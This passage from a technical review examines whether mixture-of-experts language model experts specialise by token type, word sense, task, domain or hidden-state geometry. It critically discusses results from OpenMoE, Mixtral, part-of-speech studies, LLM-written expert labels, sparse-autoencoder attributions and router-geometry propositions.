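Experts specialised little by source, such as books or code, or by programming language. They specialised more by natural language. Simplified and traditional Chinese both went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean both went more often to expert 14. Experts specialised most by token type. The tokens "ed" and "an" each went to only a few experts, although "ed" can end many different words.

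The team called this context-independent specialisation and used it to explain the weaker patterns. Its tokeniser usually gives different languages different tokens, so an expert that seems to specialise in Chinese could just be responding to Chinese tokens. Mathematics and code often went to expert 21, whose preferred tokens include "=" and the line break. This is the most ambitious version of the view, because it treats apparent subject specialists as specialists in the subject's vocabulary.

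The favourite-token lists partly support the claim. Expert 31's list includes "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's includes "have", "has" and "had". Both lists also contain very common tokens, such as "of" for expert 31 and "the" for expert 30, which suggests that the team ranked tokens by count. Both also include the endings "ed", "ing" and "s". This overlap is compatible with sorting by type, because each token goes to two experts and these endings may all go to these two.

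The routing also settled early. The team compared checkpoints saved 200 billion training tokens apart and found that the expert preferences of the tokens "ed" and "an" were almost the same in each, even though it had changed the training objective and the share of code in between. It proposed a feedback loop in which, once an expert has learned to process a type, sending that type to another expert raises the loss, so training sends it back. The team inferred that the router learns its assignments around the warm-up stage, the opening phase of training, and suggested removing the trainable router after that. The printed comparison covers only those two tokens, both common, so it supports early freezing less strongly than it supports the plausibility of the feedback loop.

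Fixed assignments caused a practical problem. In these models an expert can process only a limited number of tokens, and the layer drops any that arrive once the expert is full. Chat instructions have a different mix of tokens from the training text, so they overfilled some experts, and the layer dropped many tokens near the end of a conversation. Fine-tuning on such conversations made no significant difference, as one would expect if the assignments no longer change.

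The team then checked two models from other developers. DeepSeek-MoE showed the same strong dependence on token type, while Mistral's Mixtral did not. The team suggested that Mixtral's developers had probably used sparse upcycling, so the experts started out alike and the hidden states already carried much of the context. If so, experts tend to sort tokens by type when a model is trained from scratch.

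### Mixtral: syntax rather than topic

Mistral's researchers reached a milder conclusion about the same model. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined whether any of its experts specialised in subjects such as biology or philosophy. Mixtral selects two of eight experts in each of 32 layers. The team counted these selections in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer on text from several sources.

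It found no obvious pattern by topic. The loads were very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. They differed slightly only for a collection of synthetic mathematics problems, mostly in the first and last layers.

The team then coloured each token in some sample texts by its first-choice expert. In Python code, indentation always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Words such as "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert, even though they consist of several tokens. The team read this as a sign of "structured syntactic behavior". A router that sorts tokens by type would treat indentation this way. The result for "Question" fits this view less well, because the pieces of a split word are different types, and the router must also have some information that they belong together.

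Jiang and colleagues also counted how often two consecutive tokens have the same first-choice expert. Random assignment would give 12.5%. Depending on the text, the figure was between 13.6 and 14.9% in the first layer and between 23.6 and 28.4% in the middle layer. Neighbouring tokens are usually of different types, so if type alone determined the expert, and loads were reasonably even, the figure should stay fairly close to chance in every layer. It does in the first layer, but the higher figure in the middle layer suggests that neighbouring tokens have by then come to share something that affects routing, most likely context.

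### Parts of speech in six models

Readers can easily read too much into coloured samples. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) used counts instead in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six open models and labelled each token by part of speech, such as noun, verb or punctuation mark.

For their main score, they take one layer and one part of speech and rank the experts by how many of its tokens each receives. They then compute the share of those tokens that go to the top k experts, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token, and average this share over all layers and 13 parts of speech. An even spread would give k/E, where E is the number of experts in a layer. A score of 100% would mean that every noun in a layer goes to the same k experts, and likewise for every other part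 of speech.

| Model | Selected experts | Top-k share | Even spread | Ratio | Mean divergence | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 5.8 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
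| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

All six models score 25 to 36 percentage points above the even spread, but that baseline is lenient. Choosing the busiest experts after counting raises the score, and an expert with a heavy overall load could rank first for every part of speech without preferring any of them.

The mean divergence avoids this problem. It is D(e) from the PMI calculation, with parts of speech in place of token types. It compares each expert's mixture with that of the whole corpus, so a heavy load alone does not raise it. On this measure Mixtral and DBRX are clearly the least specialised, as the explanation in *OpenMoE* implies for Mixtral. The ratios show the same pattern but exaggerate the gap, because they cannot exceed 4 in those two models and could reach 15 in Qwen's.

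Punctuation gives the clearest result. In the best layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, the top two experts handle 84.5% of it, compared with 58 to 62% for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Punctuation consists of a few token types, while nouns consist of thousands, so a router that responds to types would concentrate punctuation in a few experts much more easily than nouns.

It is unclear whether the router responds to grammar or only to the word. Antoine and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from the experts it passed through across all layers. Its accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.89, whereas guessing the most common part of speech for each word form gives 0.91. The researchers reasonably point out that their classifier never sees the word, so doing nearly as well is an achievement. But the result also means that the routes need not contain any grammatical information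 beyond what the word itself provides. The researchers split the training and test data by token, so the same word can occur in both, and the classifier could learn a word's usual route together with its usual part of speech. Testing words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb, would better show whether the router responds to grammar.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. OLMoE has the lowest accuracy although it is furthest above the even spread. The classifier appears to have received the experts' index numbers as ordinary numbers, which would make expert 5 look closer to expert 6 than to expert 40. Because the numbering is arbitrary, this would lower accuracy most in models with many experts. The three models with 60 or more experts do have the three lowest accuracies.

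In three of the models, DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, hiding the first layers from the classifier hurt its performance more than hiding the last ones. This is consistent with the early routers depending most on the word. The study used only fairly short English sentences as input and did not cover text the models generated.

### Replacing the router with a table

If a token's type determines its route, a fixed table should be able to do much of what the router does. There is some direct support for this. *ST-MoE* cites earlier experiments in which a random but fixed hash of the token performed competitively with learned routing, and raises the question of how this could happen if learned specialisation mattered. DeepSeek V4, a large modern model, uses hash routing in its first layers. Both facts show that sorting by type is good enough in some layers, but a learned router may still be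 doing something else.

*Semantic Parallelism* (2025) tests learned routers more directly. It counts how often each token type activates each expert when DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B process chat data and other text, which gives the same table of counts that PMI starts from. The paper reports that a given token goes to the same few experts whatever the context, and it uses the table to predict routes so that a token and its experts can be placed on the same processor. This is probably the best recent evidence for the view, because the predictions have to be useful in a working system. However, scheduling tolerates errors, and the paper refines its predictions with information about the experts chosen in other layers.

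Researchers can also try to infer tokens from the experts selected for them. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reports that a record of the selected experts reveals nearly as much as the text itself. It also estimates that the selections in layers 1 to 7 are highly informative about one another, as they would be if the routers in those layers all relied mainly on token type. But a token can be recovered from its whole route even if every expert on that route handles a broad mixture of tokens, because a few selections in each of many layers allow enough combinations to identify the token.

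*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) looks at whole routes for this reason. Some routes mostly carry punctuation, and others carry people's names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", or expressions of time. These groups appeared with both ordinary routers and the paper's own design. The type of router seems to have little effect on how coherent the lists of tokens are. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, a separate language model rated how similar each expert's top 20 tokens were, and the average ratings for two kinds of router differed by only 0.001.

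Individual experts can still be quite selective. In a 16-expert model described in *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), one expert was the first choice for 71% of proper nouns and another for 78% of code tokens. The other experts handled broader mixtures of tokens. A table of only those two selective experts would look much like the tables from 2021 and 2022.

### What later work disputed

The evidence counts most against the claim that context hardly matters. *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) challenged this claim using pairs of words in annotated contexts, although it also found that decoder layers are much less sensitive to context than encoder layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a routing similarity of 0.828 between two occurrences of the same token in the first layer, and lower similarity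 in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues saw the same decline for "apple", and Zhou and colleagues found that the same token types use different neurons in different domains. Token type still influences routing in these results, but it dominates mainly in the layers near the input.

The method of balancing loads may also have produced the finding that experts do not specialise by subject or language. *ST-MoE* balanced loads within groups of usually two to four sequences, which contain only one or a few languages. This discourages an expert for French in the same way that micro-batch balancing discourages an expert for code. It does not discourage an expert for commas, since nearly every group contains plenty of them.

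*ST-MoE* gives this as the likely reason why its multilingual experts did not divide up the languages. In its experiments, balancing globally usually made both the balance and the model worse, so the paper left the matter open. Qiu and colleagues later made global balancing work, so some of the early evidence for sorting by type may reflect a training choice that other developers have since changed.

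## The view that experts serve tasks, meanings or domains that token lists miss

If routing depended only on the token type, "carry" would reach the same experts in "they carry camping gear" and "sounds carry over water". Researchers who hold the second view think that something other than the token type often determines which positions an expert processes, but they disagree on whether it is the sense of the word, the subject of the text or the task the model has to do next.

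### The same word in two senses

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested the "carry" case directly. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences from a benchmark in which each pair shares a word, used either in the same sense or in two different ones. For each pair, they counted how many experts the router selected for the word in both sentences. In a second test, they replaced one word in a sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid" and then with "notable", and checked which replacement shared more experts with the original.

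Two random selections of k experts out of E have k²/E experts in common on average, so raw overlap is not comparable between models. The team corrected for this with

$$\text{score}=\frac{o/k-k/E}{1-k/E}$$

where o is the number of shared experts. The score is 0 at chance and 1 when the selections are identical. Sharing half the selected experts scores 0.33 in Mixtral, which selects two of eight, and 0.48 in DeepSeek-R1, which selects eight of 256.

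In all six models, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, overlap was higher when the sense stayed the same, and higher for the synonym than for the other replacement. Both differences were statistically significant but small, a few hundredths on a scale where identical selections score 1, so most of the overlap remained when the sense changed. The differences were largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with model size.

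The synonym test is the weaker of the two. "Glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar vectors before the first layer, so a router that ignored context could still send them to the same experts. The word-sense test holds the token fixed, but sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to share a subject, and the router may be responding to that instead. The prompts also asked each model to define the word, which makes its meaning matter more than it would in ordinary text. Olson and colleagues do establish that context changes the routing of a fixed token in a way related to meaning.

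### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues tried to describe what each expert is for. They first trained classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as adjectives, fractions in LaTeX and loops in code, from as few as one neuron. Classifiers that used a single neuron in an expert often did nearly as well as those that used many, while classifiers for ordinary models needed more neurons. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. If an expert's neurons mostly respond to one concept each, and the router restricts what reaches them, it might be possible to describe the whole expert's role in a sentence.

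The comparison somewhat favours the experts. The team kept the best result from anywhere in each model, and OLMoE has about a million expert neurons to search, against 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B. The team also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it.

To get the labels, the team ran two million tokens through the models in 32-token snippets. For each expert, it kept the 40 snippets with the highest peaks of activity, measured by the length of the expert's output vector times its gating weight. It gave 20 of these to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak. The team found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix directly to an expert's output. Gemini wrote a label of three to twelve words for each expert.

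A second prompt tested the label by giving Gemini ten of the expert's remaining snippets, mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer, and asking which ones fitted. The F1 score combines precision (the share of accepted snippets that belonged to the expert) with recall (the share of the expert's snippets that Gemini accepted). Accepting all 20 snippets would score 0.67. Accepting eight of the expert's ten and two of the others would score 0.8.

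The team labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts. Most scored above 0.8. Scores were highest in Qwen3, often above 0.9, which the team links to that model's sparser routing.

Some of the labels are very narrow. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. It is most active on indexed variables and single-letter symbols inside dense formulas, and promotes closing braces. Its label had a perfect score. A Qwen3 expert responds to Iran's administrative geography and promotes place names and stock phrases from census entries.

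The best example supporting this view is an OLMoE expert for role-playing games, whose label scored 0.82. The router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where a game term is likely to follow. After "go into" in a post about an online game, the expert promotes "instance" and "dungeon". A list of the tokens it receives would contain mainly connectives.

When labels failed, they were often too specific. One ERNIE expert is active where a text explains why something matters. In 12 of its 20 snippets, the sentence began with "this" or "that", so the label required a demonstrative pronoun. The scorer then rejected nine out of ten valid examples, and the label's F1 was 0.18. A Qwen3 expert involved in general explanation got a label about philosophy, law and logic because its snippets mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates. A low score can therefore come from a bad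 label even when the expert has a describable role.

The high scores also need some caution because the test snippets come from the same 40 peaks as the snippets used to produce the label, which makes them weak evidence of what the expert does at an ordinary position. A good label may also fit more than one expert. In OLMoE's second layer, expert 7 handles mid-word tokens in "proper nouns, specialized terminology, or technical abbreviations", and expert 8 handles them in "proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers". The team's separate trigger-and-target test, which uses new sentences written from the labels, is a stricter check.

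The labels are also more compatible with the first view than the team's conclusion is. Herbst and colleagues write that experts are not simple token-level processors, but a token list would adequately describe at least two experts in layer 25 of ERNIE, which has 28 layers. One expert's label is about the letter "j", and the other's is about a capital "G" at the start of names.

### Scores for what experts receive and promote

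Labels depend on the model that writes them, so the team also measured specialisation numerically. It ran k-means clustering on the model's final matrix to group the vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. This tends to put tokens with related meanings or grammatical roles together. One of the 10 clusters consists of word stems, one of the 1,000 covers economic terms, and one of the 5,000 contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

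The routing score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distribution over these clusters of the tokens an expert receives and the layer's average. The functional score is the same measure for the tokens the expert promotes. The divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, which keeps it between 0, if they are identical, and 1, if they don't overlap.

An expert that received only a few hundred tokens would differ from the layer's average by chance. To correct for this, the team simulated a random expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average distribution, and subtracted its expected divergence from the real expert's. Without this baseline, the least-used experts would tend to look the most specialised.

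In OLMoE, the routing scores peak in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle layers. The functional scores rise steeply in the late layers, and the scores for 5,000 clusters become much higher than those for 10. The team doesn't rely on functional scores in early layers because hidden states there are still far from the output vocabulary, which makes the logit lens noisy.

The scores for three individual experts show how far the two measures can diverge.

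| OLMoE expert | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Name fragments (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

A token list describes the name-fragment expert well. The expert receives pieces such as "iy" and "awa", often from Asian and African names, and promotes a varied set of other fragments. Its routing scores are among the highest in the model. The other two experts receive ordinary tokens but produce unusual outputs, so a measure based only on routing misses most of their specialisation.

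The PMI list of an expert that serves a task, meaning or domain might still contain a clue to its role, since rare tokens can score highly even when the expert receives mostly ordinary ones. "Warlocks" might well top the list for a role-playing expert, but a reader couldn't tell from the list alone that the word reflected the expert's real role.

Herbst and colleagues also use the scores to argue that late experts specialise in tasks rather than domains. They expected a domain expert to have a high functional score even with 10 clusters, and a task expert to have one only with many. This argument is less convincing, because finer clusters raise the score of almost any expert, including one that specialises in a domain. The role-playing expert, which plainly specialises in a subject, also has the same profile as the one that closes brackets. The scores are good evidence that the output of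 late experts is narrow, but they don't show whether it is limited to a task or to a topic.

### Splitting a feature over the experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to the clusters in *SAE Interprets MoE*. The five cluster counts were chosen by hand, so the scores show which of those counts fits an expert best, not the distinctions present in the model itself. The team, from ByteDance and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, takes its categories from a sparse autoencoder instead.

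A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct a vector using a few active units out of a very large number. Language models appear to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. The autoencoder is meant to separate them, so that each of its units, called features, responds to one recognisable thing. The team trained one autoencoder on the output of the mixture-of-experts layer at each of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each autoencoder has 1,048,576 features for a vector of 2,048 numbers, and keeps at most 100 features active at any position.

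Features suit this layer because their activations divide neatly among the experts. A feature i has a weight vector w_i and a bias b_i. When it is active, its activation is w_i · y + b_i, where y is the layer's output. Since y is the sum of the selected experts' outputs multiplied by their gating weights,

$$a_i=b_i+\sum_{j\in S(h)} g_j(h)\,\big(w_i\cdot F_j(h)\big)$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's exact contribution. Suppose three selected experts have gating weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the products of w_i with their outputs are 0.6, 3 and −0.5. Their contributions are then 0.3, 0.9 and −0.1, and with a bias of 0.1, the activation is 1.2. The second expert supplies three quarters of the experts' positive contributions, although the first has a larger gating weight.

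The split is exact for the feature, but the features describe the layer imperfectly. At layer 30, the autoencoder does not reproduce 25.1% of the variance in the output. Zhuo and colleagues also warn that one concept can be divided among several features.

To summarise how much each expert contributes to each feature, the team turned the positive contributions at each position into shares, averaged these over 1.5 billion tokens and rescaled them so that each feature's shares add up to 1 across the 128 experts. It left out negative contributions because the record of them would be biased, since a feature that an expert suppresses completely never appears as active. An expert "dominates" a feature if its share is at least 20%.

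Contributions to an active feature are much less even than gating weights. At layer 30, the largest of the eight gating weights averages 0.231, the second largest 0.169 and the smallest 0.074. The largest contribution averages 0.512, the second largest 0.185 and the smallest 0.005.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with exactly one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
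| Features with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
| Features with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Pairs of experts with no dominated feature in common | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| Output variance not reconstructed | 12.6% | 25.1% | 7.6% |

Some of this concentration would arise in any case, because the largest of eight unequal shares is always more than an eighth. With eight independent draws from an exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. The team checked whether dropping negative contributions could explain the result, and found that this removes only 1.29 of the eight experts on average at layer 30. The team did not report a comparison with random contributions.

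The 20% threshold is also easier to meet than it looks. The team compares it with 0.8%, the share each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally. But many of these features are so narrow that they may occur in nearly the same context every time. The router would then select nearly the same eight experts, and an even split among them would give each 12.5%.

Even so, the sets of dominated features differ greatly between experts. Every expert at layer 30 dominates at least 224 features, and on average about half of those features have no other dominant expert. If contributions were spread haphazardly across the experts the router selected, experts that are often selected together would share far more features.

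### Three word clouds of expert 72

Zhuo and colleagues used these sets to make the most direct comparison yet between a token list weighted by mutual information and a description of what an expert contributes. They drew three word clouds for expert 72 in layer 30.

The first word cloud shows the tokens that the router sends to the expert, with each word sized by the total gating weight the expert has on it. Function words such as "the", "and" and "of" dominate the cloud, and we can learn almost nothing about the expert from them. The team points out that positions holding function words can carry a lot of information, but that this information is in the hidden state, not the word.

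For the second cloud, the team removed the five most frequent function words ("the", "of", "to", "and" and "a") and sized the remaining words by their contribution to the mutual information between tokens and the expert, which is essentially the weighted score p(x,e) × PMI. This cloud is more informative than the first, but one of the expert's two main themes is still barely readable.

The third cloud shows both themes. One is exercise and health, and the other is algorithms and data structures, which is barely visible in the token clouds. To make the third cloud, the team sampled up to 2,000 features that the expert dominates and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write a short explanation of each, based on ten contexts in which the feature was active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. A word's size in the cloud shows how often it appears in the explanations.

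The team gives the example of a feature that is active only at the "<=" in the loop condition of a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. This feature can add only the symbol "<=" to a token cloud, and that symbol doesn't indicate a search algorithm because it appears in all sorts of code and in mathematics. Ranking by plain PMI would not help either. It might bring up rarer words from one theme or the other, but it too scores "<=" as a type, when what matters is which occurrences reach the expert and what the expert adds there.

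The example covers only one expert, which the team chose as an illustration, and they don't report how often the second kind of cloud misses a theme among the other 127. The third cloud also has an advantage unrelated to tracing contributions, because GPT-5.5 saw the surrounding text before writing the explanations. If the model had explained the contexts of the routed tokens in the same way, some of the algorithm theme might have appeared without an autoencoder. Building that cloud would show how much of the theme comes from context and how much from looking at outputs.

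The third cloud gives each sampled feature equal weight, whether the feature is active once in a thousand tokens or once in ten million, so it shows the range of features the expert contributes to. A token cloud weighted by use is closer to showing what the expert processes most often, and for expert 72 a good part of that may really be function words.

### Narrow subjects and broad ones

Across layer 30, the explanations point to subjects much narrower than "code" or "mathematics". GPT-5.5 judged how many of each expert's features belonged to a theme, and how many features in a random sample from the other 127 experts belonged to the same theme.

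| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These large differences explain why counting experts on a corpus labelled "code" shows so little specialisation. If Java and web pages go to different experts, a count over all code averages them together.

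GPT-5.5 also gave each expert a short label based on its cloud and sorted the 128 labels into eleven domains. Computing has 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation, tables and page layout) has 21, and mathematics and reasoning has 20. Art appears only in the label for expert 54, which also covers animals. The team suggests that the model has more experts for domains with more training text, but this is a guess because Alibaba has not published the training mix. The instructions specified 6 to 13 groups and "about 10", which partly explains the number of domains.

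Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, defend the broader kind of domain that the other two teams reject. They looked for experts in mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry, and tested them by changing the router. Their method first finds the important tokens in exam questions, meaning those with a large effect on the model's prediction error according to its gradient. The top 15 to 50% count as "domain-specific" and the rest as "common". Each expert then gets a score,

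$$\text{score}(e)=p(e\mid D)\,\big[p(\text{specific}\mid e)-p(\text{common}\mid e)\big]$$

where p(e|D) is how often the router selects the expert on text from domain D, and the bracket is the share of domain-specific tokens in its intake minus the share of common ones.

The team took the highest-scoring expert for mathematics in each of ten models, ranging from 3.8 to 120 billion parameters, and multiplied its router weight by 3. All ten models then improved by 3 to 45% on a sample of mathematics questions. When the team boosted about 1% of the experts, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 74.0 to 87.5% on mathematics and from 50.2 to 79.2% on chemistry. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained only 1.3 points on mathematics.

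These gains show that the router's choices on exam questions can be improved. They are weaker evidence that the chosen experts specialise in mathematics, because the score doesn't compare one domain with another. Unlike PMI, it doesn't divide by the expert's overall load, so an expert used heavily on every kind of text can score as highly as one used heavily only on mathematics.

The bracket also makes the average expert's score negative when only 15% of tokens count as domain-specific, because that expert receives far more common tokens than specific ones. If the router selects an expert at 10% of positions and 30% of its tokens are domain-specific, it scores −0.04. An expert that the router selects at 1% of positions, with only the average 15% of domain-specific tokens, scores −0.007 and so ranks higher. Unless some expert receives mostly domain-specific tokens, an expert that receives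 very few mathematical tokens can rank first.

Do and colleagues compare their results with the unmodified models, another steering method and fine-tuning. Boosting a random expert by the same amount would be a better control, especially because the effect is erratic. On biology questions, boosting 5 or 10 experts in gpt-oss-20b lowered accuracy from 76.4% to about 73.5%, while boosting 20 raised it to 78.7%. The team also says that steering can shorten a model's reasoning, which might help with exams in any subject.

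More specialisation may not make a better model. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialise in meaning. The index does not rise steadily during training or keep rising as the model gets better at predicting text, and the paper suggests there may be an optimal level. *OpenMoE* found that the routing of two common tokens hardly changed after early training. If both results hold generally, experts' semantic specialisation can keep changing long after their token preferences have settled.

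### Tasks or domains

Herbst and colleagues hold that experts perform tasks, and that a subject only limits where a task applies. Zhuo and colleagues agree that the usual domains are too coarse, but most of the specialities they highlight are narrower subjects. According to Do and colleagues, some experts specialise in whole sciences.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Closing brackets in LaTeX is a task within mathematical writing, and completing the vocabulary of role-playing games can be described as either a task or a subject. The methods also favour different answers. Herbst's team asked for a single hypothesis about the 20 strongest snippets, which suits an expert with one clear job. Zhuo's team sampled thousands of features and allowed a label to combine several themes, as many labels do. In layer 30 of Qwen3, expert 111 covers "Python competitive programming and Star Wars",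 and expert 3 covers Christian theology and game mechanics.

Such pairings make it hard to treat an expert as a unit with one purpose. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* draws the stronger conclusion that individual experts keep several unrelated meanings, and that a coherent function appears only in the whole path a token takes through the layers. In the six architectures it covers, the same token, such as a colon, can follow different paths. If that is right, both teams' labels describe the wrong unit, the expert rather than the path, though Herbst's team does not claim that each of its experts has only one meaning.

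The factual question is how an expert behaves when a subject appears without its usual operation, or the operation appears in another subject. An expert for closing brackets should be active in Python as well as in LaTeX, while an expert for LaTeX should be active even in LaTeX text with no bracket to close. Judging by the labels, one layer can contain both kinds. In layer 30, expert 50 handles Java across import statements, database code and Android, while expert 35 handles punctuation and separators in any sort of code or notation.

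## The view that routing follows hidden-state geometry and resists human labels

A router's only input is the hidden state, so if it sends "carry" to different experts in different sentences, the vectors for "carry" must already differ in a way that a linear map can detect. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that specialisation is a property of how a model arranges its hidden states, and that the router only turns this arrangement into a choice of experts. On this view, explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining hidden states, which is an open problem even for models without experts.

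### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Their first proposition compares the scores that a router matrix W gives to two hidden states, h_i and h_j. The scores differ by W(h_i − h_j), and a matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, so nearby hidden states must get similar scores. To sharpen this, take the r directions that account for most of the length of the hidden states in a sample of text, and let Π project a vector onto them. Then

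$$\|Wh_i-Wh_j\|\le\|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i-h_j)\|+\|W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

Here ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector lying in the main directions, and the last term covers the other directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, almost all of the difference between hidden states lay in the 1,200 main directions, out of 2,048 in total.

The team checked the relationship on 16 sequences of web text, in the middle layer of five models. It plotted the distance between each pair of hidden states against the distance between their scores, and the points formed a triangle. Close hidden states had close scores, while distant ones had scores anywhere from nearly equal to far apart. The team found a similar pattern for whole sequences when it compared 100 from the web with 100 from mathematics text. Pairs from different sources tended to have less similar hidden states, which may be enough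 for different domains to use different experts.

The proposition limits only the scores, and a small change in scores can still replace an expert that only just made the top k. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the kth and the next highest score. With scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and k equal to 2, the gap is 0.5, so changes below 0.25 don't alter the selection.

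Many tokens seem to sit near such a boundary. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions of hidden states from mathematics text, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

### Different hidden states can share experts

The paper's abstract calls similarity between hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. But many pairs of distant hidden states also get similar scores, which contradicts "necessary".

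One cause is that most of the hidden state has no effect on routing. Adding the same amount to every expert's score changes neither the selection nor the softmax weights, so only the differences between scores matter. With E experts, at most E − 1 of these differences are independent. Labzin and colleagues isolated the directions that produce them in four models and found that these directions alone reproduce the selected experts exactly. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and 2,880 numbers in each hidden state, at most 31 directions can affect routing. Two hidden states that differ only in the other 2,849 directions get the same experts, however far apart they are.

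Top-k selection discards more information, because it uses only the order of the scores. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) describes the result as a type of Voronoi diagram, which divides the space of hidden states into cells, one for each set of k experts that can be selected together. An expert is active in every cell whose set includes it. These cells form a single convex region when k is 1, but they need not when k is larger.

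Suppose a router selects the two highest-scoring of three experts. It gives one token the scores 1, 3 and 0, and another the scores 1, 0 and 3, so it selects the first expert for both. A token halfway between them would score 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and the router would not select the first expert. An expert can therefore receive two quite different kinds of token and nothing in between, and a search for what its tokens have in common may find nothing.

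### What load balancing pushes the router to ignore

The second proposition concerns what all tokens share. It treats each hidden state as a common vector μ plus an individual part ξ_i, with individual parts that average to zero. In place of the usual balancing loss, it uses the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even spread:

$$h_i=\mu+\xi_i,\qquad L=\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i)-\frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1}\Big\|^2$$

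The bold **1** is a vector of E ones. When scores are small, softmax is nearly linear: an expert's probability is 1/E, plus 1/E times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score. Averaging over the tokens cancels the individual parts and leaves

$$L\approx\frac{1}{E^2}\,\big\|W\mu-\overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf{1}\big\|^2$$

where the bar denotes the mean over the experts. This reaches zero only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and in that case μ has no effect on which experts win.

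Real training also rewards predicting the next token, so Wang and colleagues expect routers to weaken shared directions rather than ignore them. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the router responds less to the main shared direction than to the next two. They found no such signs in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, which balance their loads without the auxiliary loss. But these two models also used a different optimiser, Muon, which the team found changes the geometry of hidden states, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

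The proposition offers a plausible reason why balancing within micro-batches prevents experts from specialising by domain. If a batch contains only code, being code is one of the things its tokens share, so the loss discourages routing based on it. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, OpenMoE used this kind of balancing. That may be why its experts hardly specialised by subject. Wang and colleagues attribute OpenMoE's other main result, that routing does not depend on context, to insufficient training.

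### Sixty models, thirty problems

If routing followed the content of a text, two solutions to the same mathematics problem should use mostly the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking which experts three mixture-of-experts models used for solutions to 30 problems from the February 2025 HMMT, a competition for secondary-school students. The solutions were written by 60 reasoning models. Expert numbers don't correspond across models, so each comparison has to be between two texts in the same mixture-of-experts model.

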